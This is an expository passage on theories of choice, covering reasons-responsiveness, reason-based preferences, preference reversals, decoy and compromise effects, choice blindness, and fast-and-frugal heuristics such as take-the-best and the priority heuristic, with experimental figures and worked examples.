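The raise makes the army better than it was, but not better than the priesthood. One decision rule permits any option that ranks highest on at least one function, so it forbids the chaplaincy, which ranks highest on none. A more permissive rule allows any option that no single rival beats on every function, so it permits the chaplaincy. Under either rule, the theory often predicts only that the person will choose from a certain set of options.

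The Boltzmann rule makes a definite but wrong prediction here. If people split evenly between the army and the priesthood, the rule gives the two careers equal utility. It then predicts that the share of people choosing a better-paid army post over the priesthood will equal the share choosing it over the original army post. But a small raise might win over very few would-be priests, while almost everyone joining the army would take it.

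Incomplete preferences can leave a person worse off. Someone with the better-paid army post could swap it for the priesthood, and later swap the priesthood for the original, lower-paid army post. Each swap is permissible on its own, but the person ends up in the same career with less pay. Someone who has settled on a career and doesn't reopen the question will avoid this loss, even though that career was no better than the other.

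### Reasons-responsiveness

A person who could never abandon a plan would seem to be acting under a compulsion. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how open to reasons people must be to be responsible for what they do. They examined the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. They had in mind cases like one that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, in which someone acts on their own decision, unaware that a bystander would have forced them to do the same thing if they had wavered. The person could not have done otherwise, but still seems responsible because the bystander never interfered.

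It would be too strict to require that the mechanism always respond to good reasons, since weak-willed people are often responsible for what they do. It would be too lenient to require only that it would respond in one possible case. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* includes the example of a shoplifter who passes this lenient test but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza therefore set different standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them:

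- Receptivity: across a range of possible cases, the mechanism recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of them are moral reasons.
- Reactivity: in at least one possible case where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same mechanism leads the person to do otherwise for that reason.

Suppose an addict takes a drug tonight and misses a child's school concert. To test for receptivity, we ask what the addict would count as a sufficient reason to abstain. Someone who would count a price of $200 as sufficient, but not a price of $300, fails the test because the pattern makes no sense. If this addict's pattern does make sense and includes the child's disappointment, we then ask whether anything would make the addict abstain, such as a police officer in the room. If the officer's presence would be enough, the addict is responsible for taking the drug. If no reason would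 be enough, the urge is irresistible and the addict isn't responsible for taking it, although they may be responsible for having become addicted.

Alfred Mele objected that one such case is not enough. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss his example of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years despite his family's efforts. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone if his house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more, so he passes the test for reactivity. Yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for staying at home.

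Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible but not necessarily to blame. They want to distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge. How much blame he deserves is a separate question, which depends partly on the extreme incentive he would need. They also hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", so a mechanism that can respond to the fire can also respond to the wedding.

The claim about reactivity is the weak point. A fire might get Fred out of the house by triggering a different mechanism, such as panic, and then his leaving would tell us nothing about the mechanism that normally keeps him in. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) offers psychopathy as evidence that reactivity consists of at least two separate systems. Other philosophers have proposed treating control as a matter of degree that depends on how much circumstances would have to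 change for the person to act differently. On this view, Fred has very little control, and an addict who would abstain for $50 has much more.

### Preferences that follow from reasons

Fischer and Ravizza asked what someone would do if the reasons were different. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) formally modelled how a person's preferences change with the reasons that motivate them. A reason in the model is a statement that is true of some options and false of others, such as "health care is available to everyone". Only some reasons motivate the person at any moment. The person may not have noticed the others, or may have decided that they don't count.

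The model has two axioms. If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them. If a further reason starts to motivate the person but is true of neither option, the preference between them stays the same. Someone who begins to care about Bordeaux with dinner, for instance, has no new ground for choosing between two restaurants that serve no wine. Dietrich and List proved that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single way of ranking combinations of reasons can generate them all:

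x ≽ y if and only if the motivating reasons true of x rank at least as high as the motivating reasons true of y

In the simplest case, each reason has a fixed weight. Suppose a voter gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone, and 1 to its being cheap for the voter. Four possible policies then score as follows:

| What motivates the voter | For everyone and cheap | For everyone, not cheap | Cheap, not for everyone | Neither |
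|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only access for everyone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only low cost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A voter who thinks only about cost prefers the cheap policy that leaves some people out. Once access for everyone also motivates the voter, the preference reverses, even though the voter still weighs reasons the same way and need not have learned any new fact. Discussion can therefore change what people want as well as what they believe. The model also distinguishes disagreement between voters who are motivated by different reasons from disagreement between voters who weigh the same reasons differently.

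The choice a person faces can affect which reasons they consider. Suppose a Hummer is fast and big, a sports Beetle is fast and green, and a family hybrid is big and green. A buyer who attends only to the differences between two cars might put speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. This buyer takes the Beetle over the hybrid, the hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle, so no single ranking of the cars fits these choices. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) also allows for reasons that concern the context of the choice, such as a slice of cake being the last one on the plate.

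### Can a utility function include all this?

A decision theorist can reply that none of this requires a new theory. If Colin cares about keeping promises, a broken promise is part of the outcome and lowers its utility. Changing a plan can also lower utility. Even the car buyer's preferences no longer form a circle if "a Beetle when the alternative was a hybrid" and "a Beetle when the alternative was a Hummer" count as different outcomes. Dietrich and List partly agree. In their extension to uncertain options, the person maximises expected utility at any given moment, and the standard theory is the special case in which the motivating reasons are fixed and numerous enough to allow any utilities.

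The reply is right about what is mathematically possible. But if an outcome can include the other options available, no set of choices between pairs can form a cycle, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. The utility function can then record what a person chose in each situation without giving any guidance about the next one.

Two different utility functions predict that Colin will choose the private school. One gives the book no value, and the other gives it a high value but treats breaking the promise as very bad. His choices while the promise is in force may never distinguish them. But if his wife releases him from the promise, the first function still predicts the private school and the second predicts the state school. A decision theorist can use the second function, but would need to know Colin's reasons to choose it over the first.

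Fitting a separate utility function for every state of mind also takes far more data. If each of ten reasons may or may not motivate a person, there are 1,024 possible sets of motivating reasons. If every combination of reasons is possible, the separate functions need 59,049 values in total. A single ranking of the kind Dietrich and List describe needs at most 1,024 values, or ten if the weights simply add up. A modeller with the right ten weights could predict choices in states of mind that nobody has observed.

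A utility function can predict people's choices well and still explain them poorly. Frankfurt contrasted an addict who is glad to be addicted with one who hates it. The two might take the drug equally often and accept the same payment to give it up, so the same utility function would fit both, even though only the addict who hates being addicted has a reason to thank a friend who throws the drug away.

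The reason-based model has a similar weakness if the modeller can choose the reasons after seeing the choice. In the running example, suppose people value money in proportion to its amount but mind getting nothing after turning down a sure gain as much as losing $2,000. The 80% gamble is then worth $3,200 − $400 = $2,800, which is less than the sure $3,000. In the long-odds choice neither option is certain, so the extra reason doesn't apply, and the chance of $4,000 is worth $800 while the chance of $3,000 is worth $750. The model gives both popular answers, but only because the modeller picked the extra reason to produce them. It also makes one testable prediction, that people will switch to the gamble as soon as the chance of $3,000 falls from 100% to 99%.

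Dietrich and List's defence of their second axiom shows how easily such predictions can become untestable. They imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol, until he starts to care about having Bordeaux with dinner. He then prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They answer that a second reason, sophisticated food, must have begun to motivate him at the same time. They may be right, but if a modeller can always add another reason, no behaviour could count against the axiom. The model has an advantage over a flexible utility function only if there is independent evidence of which reasons motivated the person. The obvious way to get that evidence is to ask the person, but psychologists have found that people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards.

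## Preferences formed while choosing (from 1971)

Asking people for their reasons is useful only if they had a preference, and some grounds for it, before being asked. In the 1970s psychologists began to suspect that people often work out what they prefer while answering, so the form of the question and the other options available influence the answer.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

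The early evidence came from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs like this one:

- The likely bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Over six such pairs, the students chose the likely bet about half the time. About an hour later, they saw each bet on its own and gave the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it. Psychologists call the common pattern a preference reversal.

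Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, since 65% of the students never rated a preference as "slight". Random error doesn't explain them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a proportion p of the true preferences were for the likely bet in both tasks, and students made errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the results of their three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it cannot exceed 0.25.

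Their explanation was that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. On average, the students priced long shots $3.56 above their expected value and likely bets 7 cents below. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

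Someone who answers this way can lose money. In an experiment with real payoffs, a student three times chose a nearly certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600. According to the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, his final prices were 400 points for the likely bet and 550 for the long shot. He should be willing to buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the likely bet, and sell that for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer, and the same trades could be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in this experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about such a series of trades. Two refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt about the bets.

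Economists suspected that the reversals were an artifact of the laboratory, although Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* had reported them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they had designed their experiments to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen ways to explain the reversals away, including weak incentives, confusion, and the experimenters being psychologists. When their students received a flat fee, those who chose the likely bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. When the students' pay depended on their answers, they did so 70% of the time.

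The remaining technical objection was that the usual method of paying people to state honest prices works only if they obey the independence axiom, which many people violate. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a payment method that doesn't depend on the axiom and still found the reversals. They also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, which let them trace about two thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the long shot alone and only a tenth to circular preferences.

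### Looking for a reason

People may price and choose differently because the tasks are different. More broadly, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed in *Reason-based choice* that when a choice is hard, people look for a reason that would justify one of the options to themselves or to others, and the way the choice is put to them affects which reasons they find. In an experiment by Slovic that they describe, people filled in a missing amount to make two gift packages of cash and coupons equally attractive, then chose between the packages a week later. If the packages really were equal, people should have split evenly, but 88% chose the one that was better on the component they considered more important.

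The custody problem is the best-known illustration. Parent A is average in income, health and working hours, has a reasonable rapport with the child, and has a fairly stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travels a lot for work, has an extremely active social life and has minor health problems. When Shafir asked people which parent should get sole custody, 64% said B. When he asked others which parent should be denied it, 55% said B. Denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, so B's two shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir argued that people asked to award custody look for reasons in a parent's favour, people asked to deny it look for reasons against, and B has more of both.

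The result has not replicated well, although the explanation is attractive. In Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, several thousand people answered the problem, and B's two shares added up to about 93%. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems of this kind with 1,026 people. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect.

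The Hawaii problem has fared better. Students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and been offered a cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days.

| What the student knows | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed the exam | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result comes out the day after tomorrow | 32% | 7% | 61% |

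Someone who would buy the trip whether they passed or failed the exam doesn't need the result to decide, and by Savage's sure-thing principle should buy now. Shafir and colleagues suggest that a student who passed sees the trip as a reward, and a student who failed sees it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know the result yet has neither reason to buy, and pays to learn the result before deciding.

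A simpler explanation is that some students wait because they want the trip only if they pass, and others because they want it only if they fail. To check this, the researchers asked another 123 people what they would choose after each result. Two thirds made the same choice both times, so at most a third had any use for the information, yet 61% in the original experiment had been willing to pay for it.

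A version with gambles gave a similar pattern. Students who had won $200 or lost $100 on a coin toss could play again on the same terms. 69% played again when they knew they had won and 59% when they knew they had lost, but only 36% when they didn't yet know the result. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems with 890 people in 2021 and found a Hawaii effect as large as the original, but no clear effect in the gambles.

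The running example also fits this account. Anyone can give a reason for taking a guaranteed $3,000, and when the choice is between a 25% and a 20% chance, the obvious reason to give is the larger prize. But such reasons are easy to think of once the popular answers are known, as Shafir and colleagues admit about reasons in general. Their proposal is most useful where it predicts something new, and its boldest predictions are about how a choice is affected by the other options available.

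### How the menu changes the choice

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior option, called a decoy, can increase the share of people who choose the option it resembles. This is the attraction effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) produced a clear example in *The Limits of Attraction*, with 791 people and three gambles. The decoy had the same 28% chance of winning as the riskier gamble but a smaller prize. Some people saw the chances as numbers, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel.

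| Menu | 73% chance of $12 | 28% chance of $33 | 28% chance of $30 (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, no decoy | 79% | 21% | |
| Numbers, with decoy | 63% | 37% | under 1% |
| Wheels, no decoy | 66% | 34% | |
| Wheels, with decoy | 65% | 35% | under 1% |

When the gambles were described with numbers, adding a $30 decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. On the reason-based account, people find it hard to say whether a better chance outweighs a bigger prize, but with the decoy present they can at least say that the $33 gamble is better than the $30 one.

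No fixed utilities can produce this result, even with Boltzmann noise. With utilities U(33), U(12) and U(30), the chance of choosing the $33 gamble from all three is

P = exp(βU(33)) / [exp(βU(33)) + exp(βU(12)) + exp(βU(30))]

The decoy adds a positive term to the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top unchanged, so the share can only fall from 21%. The share still can't rise if utilities vary from moment to moment or from person to person, as long as they don't depend on the menu. Whenever the $33 gamble is the best of the three options, it is also the best of the original two, so adding a third can't make it the best more often.

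The compromise effect is the tendency to favour an option more when it lies between the others. In an experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, people split evenly between a $170 and a $240 camera. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 57% took the $240 camera and the rest divided about equally between the other two. The middle camera is easy to justify because it is better than the $170 model and costs less than the $470 one. Under the Boltzmann rule, an even split implies equal utilities, so the two original cameras should have remained equally popular when the third was added.

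Adding a good option can also make people put off a decision. When a one-day sale offered only a popular Sony CD player for $99, 66% of people said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When the sale also included a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait.

### How common are attraction effects?

The lower half of the table shows why the attraction effect is in doubt. When the same chances appeared as wheels, the decoy made no difference. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. In 19 of them, people chose between things like drinks, jelly beans, films and apartments shown with a photograph of the view, and none of the 19 showed an attraction effect. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, as if the bad version had spoiled the good one. The effect appeared in four of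 the five cases where the options were described only by numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or touch at least one of the qualities that mattered. The team also failed to reproduce five published attraction effects with realistic products.

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that none of this is surprising, because whether a decoy works depends on what else drives the choice. Someone who loves cherry and hates grape won't change flavours because of a decoy, and a decoy can't work if people don't notice that it is inferior. Simonson maintains that the effect often appears in properly designed studies and real markets, particularly where price is one of the attributes.

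The reply fits the Kool-Aid results better than the wheel results. Only one of the 204 people who saw wheels with the decoy chose the decoy, so they had evidently noticed that it was inferior. In a study of televisions with stated prices, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when people saw the picture instead. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 tests produced a reliable attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes the effect as one that once seemed large and replicable but whose scope is now in doubt. Decoys probably matter in lists of numbers, such as price plans or specification tables, and much less when people can examine the goods.

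Showing people wheels instead of numbers changed their choices nearly as much as adding the decoy did. Without the decoy, 34% of people chose the $33 gamble when they saw wheels and 21% when they saw numbers.

### Learning menu effects from data

Researchers in machine learning now estimate menu effects instead of assuming them in advance. The usual starting point is to let an option's utility depend on what else is available:

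utility of x on a menu = own value of x + effect of each other option on x + effect of each pair of other options on x + …

The Boltzmann rule keeps only the first term. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, add the effects of single options. In the gamble experiment, the decoy multiplied the odds of choosing the $33 gamble over the $12 one by about 2.2, which their model would represent as a 0.77 increase in the $33 gamble's utility relative to the $12 gamble's. They also proved that nobody can recover these effects from menus that are all the same size, so pairwise choices alone can't show what a third option would do.

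Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, instead let the menu change how much each feature matters. Using their model, they found that people on a hotel booking site picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had more stars, although such data can't show that the stars were the cause. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, added the effect of each option's position on the screen. They showed 647 people two lists of online sellers of the same bathroom scale. One seller led another by 45% to 40% on one list and trailed by 25% to 53% on the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, built a neural network whose depth limits how many options can interact. They treat an attraction effect as a positive effect of one other option, and a compromise effect as a positive effect of a pair.

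These models can predict a decoy's effect without explaining it. A modeller could interpret the extra terms as reasons for choosing that people find on each menu, or as errors in judging options whose value to them is the same on every menu.

### Do reasons cause choices or justify them?

Shafir and colleagues use "reasons" for whatever influences a decision, whether or not the person could name it. This is broader than philosophers' use of the word, but it is useful because people don't always know what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When explaining their choice, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and no one mentioned position.

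In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

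The explanations people invented in the experiment sounded much like their genuine ones, with about as much detail and confidence, which should worry anyone who relies on such explanations. People had to invent them because they had never made the choice they were explaining, so the experiment doesn't show that their original choices had no reasons behind them.

In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a general explanation for such behaviour. Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments, and only secondarily for making better decisions alone. This would explain why people mostly find arguments for what they already think. It would also explain why discussion helps. In a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, about one person in ten succeeds alone, but in one experiment about three quarters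 of small groups did.

In 2016 Mercier, Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche used the swapping trick to test the theory. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then later evaluated answers and arguments presented as other participants', one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they did so more often when it was wrong. People are apparently stricter with arguments they think are someone else's.

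Critics accept much of this evidence but doubt the conclusion about evolution. The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that people also reason to plan ahead and to deal with new problems, which would be useful even to someone with nobody to persuade. How people reason now is also weak evidence of what reasoning was originally for. Discussion helps most on problems like the card puzzle, where one person can demonstrate the answer to the rest, and few personal decisions are like that.

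A need for justification can cause a choice, so the evolutionary question matters less to a theory of choice than it seems. Simonson found in 1989 that the attraction effect was stronger when people expected to have to defend their decisions to others. They seem to have looked for the option that was easiest to defend and chosen it.

### No preference, or a distorted one?

Shafir and colleagues concluded that preferences are often "actually constructed – not merely revealed – during their elicitation". On this view, many of the students in 1971 had no ranking of the two bets until someone asked for one, and the two questions led them to form different rankings. But the students could have given the same answers if each already had a ranking and the pricing task distorted it. The 1990 experiment, which traced most reversals to overpriced long shots, fits this explanation well.

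Experience might help to tell the two apart, since people with a stored preference should return to it. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu carried out the losing trades with people who reversed their preferences, and the reversals soon disappeared. These people may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have settled on any consistent answer that stopped them losing money.

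Other experiments suggest that choosing can create a preference that lasts. When Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again, they tended to favour the ones they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) compared people who had chosen the same option, either from a pair or from a menu with a decoy. Those who had seen the decoy were less likely to show the compromise effect on a later menu, perhaps because the decoy had given them a firmer idea of what they wanted.

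The difference matters to anyone who has to pick one of the two bets for a student. If pricing distorts a settled preference, the person picking should ignore the price and go by the choice. If the student had no preference, neither answer has more authority, and whoever decides which question to ask partly decides the result. Developers who train language models on raters' judgements are in the same position.

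People do have some settled preferences. Of the 403 people who saw all three gambles, only two chose a 28% chance of $30 over the same chance of $33, whatever the format. But the menu and the format did change how people traded a better chance against a bigger prize. A utility function is supposed to measure trade-offs of this kind, yet these are also the cases where it is most doubtful that people have a preference before they are asked.

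## Simple heuristics and their environments (from 1996)

Heuristics are simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information. For example, someone who can't weigh a better chance of winning against a bigger prize can still choose by comparing only the chances or only the prizes. From the early 1970s, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used heuristics to explain why people's judgements go wrong, whereas from the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues used them to explain why people with little time or knowledge so often get things right.

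### Two schools

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the older programme with a problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that the cab was blue. Most people say there is an 80% chance that the witness is right. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report about 12 blue cabs and mistake about 17 green ones for blue, so a report of blue is right in only 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people go by the witness's reliability and neglect how rare blue cabs are.

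Critics replied that the way experimenters present such problems produces many of the errors. In one problem, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and most rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many women like Linda would fit each description, the error rate fell from 77% to 27%. In a problem about guessing people's professions, participants stopped neglecting the base rates when Gigerenzer and colleagues had them draw the descriptions blindly from an urn.

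The dispute was partly about terminology, since both schools agree that heuristics have biases. Kahneman and Tversky maintained in 1996 that it was only about terminology, but the schools disagree about when a bias is a fault. Tversky and Kahneman counted a departure from probability theory as an error. Gigerenzer asks how often a rule gives the right answer in the situations where people use it, and how much time and information it takes. The schools also disagree about what counts as an explanation. "Availability" is Tversky and Kahneman's name for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Gigerenzer wants an algorithm that specifies where people search for information, when they stop and how they then decide, so that researchers can run it on a computer.

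The two sides draw their evidence from different tasks. The cab problem supplies every number needed for an exact answer, while most everyday questions don't. So someone could get the cab problem wrong and still have good rules for answering everyday questions.

### Take-the-best

The standard example of such an algorithm comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. Their question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who doesn't know has to rely on cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when only one of the two has it. For football teams this is 87%. The algorithm, called take-the-best, has four steps:

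1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has the cue and you don't know the other to have it, stop and choose the first city.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

For Hamburg and Cologne, the search ends at the fifth cue:

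| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |

The answer is Hamburg, which is correct, as it had about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 0.95 million. The next cue, a one-letter licence plate, favours Cologne, but the person never looks it up. Each city scores five on the study's nine cues, so anyone who just counted them would have to guess. The rule also makes mistakes. It picks Bochum over Duisburg because only Bochum had a top football team, but Duisburg had about 140,000 more people.

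Because of the first step, people who recognise fewer cities can sometimes do better. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago students, the city a student recognised was larger than the one they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them. About half of all pairs then contain exactly one familiar city, and the person gets 80% of those right and 50% of the rest, or 65% overall. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them gets only 50%.

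Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with several methods that use all the cues, including multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weight for each cue. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. Take-the-best got 65.8% right and regression 65.7%, although take-the-best looked up fewer than 6 of the 20 available pieces of information on average. Two of the simpler competitors scored only about 62% because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to these methods, the gap disappeared. The contest therefore partly measured the value of recognition rather than the value of deciding by one cue.

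### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Another limitation of the contest was that the regression weights were fitted to the populations of the same cities used in the test, and the cue order for take-the-best came from those cities too. A method can do well on such a test by fitting chance patterns in the data that won't recur elsewhere.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended the comparison to 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, according to Collins in *Model complexity*. They also tested the methods on new cases, which they had not used to set the methods up. Regression fitted the known cases better than take-the-best, but take-the-best predicted the new ones better, using fewer than three cues on average. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores their validities, also predicted new cases better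 than regression.

Statisticians explain results like this by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict.

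For example, suppose a bakery sells an average of 52 rye loaves and 48 wheat loaves a day, each with a standard deviation of 10. The baker doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them from past sales. Averaging each kind separately gives unbiased estimates, each with a variance of 100 divided by the number of days on record. Using one average for both kinds gives an estimate that is biased by 2 loaves, but its variance is half as large because it draws on twice as many figures.

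| Days on record | Error with separate averages | Error with one shared average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 25 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The totals leave out the noise, which would add 100 to each. For the first twelve days the baker predicts better by ignoring the kind of loaf, and after that by taking it into account. If the true averages were 60 and 40, the shared average would be worse from the first day.

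Regression resembles the separate averages because it has to estimate a weight for every cue, allowing for how the cues overlap, and in a small sample these estimates are unreliable. Take-the-best needs only an order of cues. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2015), in *Decision Making*, report that rules based on one reason tend to predict better than regression when the outcome is hard to predict and the cues overlap a good deal. If most cues carry the same information, stopping at the first one that separates the options loses little. Take-the-best also does better when the cues differ greatly in importance. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. With four equal weights, it can disagree, because it follows the first cue even if the other three point the other way.

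Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment, so the same rule can be sensible in one place and poor in another. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier give the example of managers who count customers as active only if they have bought something in the past nine months. In one study this rule predicted future purchases better than a statistical model with four estimated parameters. Because the nine-month cutoff is fixed, the rule has no variance, though it probably has a large bias. But somebody had to learn that nine months was a good cutoff, and a company in another trade might need a different one.

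Take-the-best raises the same question, because its speed depends on already knowing the order of the cues. To work out the cue validities in the city problem, a person would need to know the populations of many cities. Counting only the cues looked up therefore understates the effort behind take-the-best. This objection doesn't favour regression, which also has to learn its weights.

Some machine-learning methods are harder to beat than regression. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that standard ones did as well as take-the-best on the city problem. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) answered that take-the-best nearly always wins when the learning sample is small. Both results fit the bakery example, where the simple method does better only until there is enough data. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, object to the traditional view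 that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy. They are right that heuristics don't always sacrifice accuracy, but the advantage in accuracy depends on having few data or a suitable environment.

### The priority heuristic

A question about city sizes has a correct answer, and a choice between gambles usually doesn't. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), nevertheless extended the approach to gambles. For gambles with two possible gains, *Beyond the Surface* (2024) gives the following steps:

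1. Compare the smallest payoffs. If they differ by more than 10% of the largest payoff on offer, choose the gamble with the higher smallest payoff.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest payoff. If they differ by more than 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where that chance is lower.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher largest payoff.

In the running example, the smallest payoffs in the first choice are $3,000 and nothing, which differ by more than $400, so the person takes the sure $3,000. In the second choice, both gambles can pay nothing, with chances of 75% and 80%. A difference of five percentage points isn't enough, so the person goes to the third step and takes the chance of $4,000. These are the two popular answers. The heuristic also gives the usual answers to Allais's questions about millions of dollars, but prospect theory with its 1992 median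 estimates does not.

The heuristic also predicts when people will switch to the $4,000. If the chances in the first choice are scaled down to c for the $3,000 and 0.8c for the $4,000, the chances of getting nothing differ by 0.2c. This exceeds 10 points only if c is above 50%, so people should switch when the chance of $3,000 falls below one half. That fits the 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, where the common ratio effect vanished at one half and above. The heuristic also predicts that if the larger prize starts with a 50% chance instead of 80%, people will switch only when the chance of the smaller prize falls below 20%, but McGranaghan and colleagues found that this starting chance made little difference.

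A more serious problem is that the heuristic never trades one feature against another. It picks a sure $11 over a 99% chance of $100, because $11 is more than 10% of $100. In a less extreme case, its first step favours a sure $8 over an 80% chance of $30, but only about a tenth of McGranaghan and colleagues' participants took the $8.

Researchers have also tested whether people follow the steps. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013) reports that people do make trade-offs when a choice is easy. That doesn't mean they calculate averages. In an earlier study in which people thought aloud, those who chose the gamble with the higher average payout had rarely worked it out. They more often made simple comparisons, such as noting that $900 is a lot more than $125. One could therefore keep the priority heuristic for hard choices, where the gambles are about equally good.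 But people would then need some way of telling that a choice is hard, which seems to require roughly comparing the gambles' overall worth, a step the heuristic was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which rule, and when?

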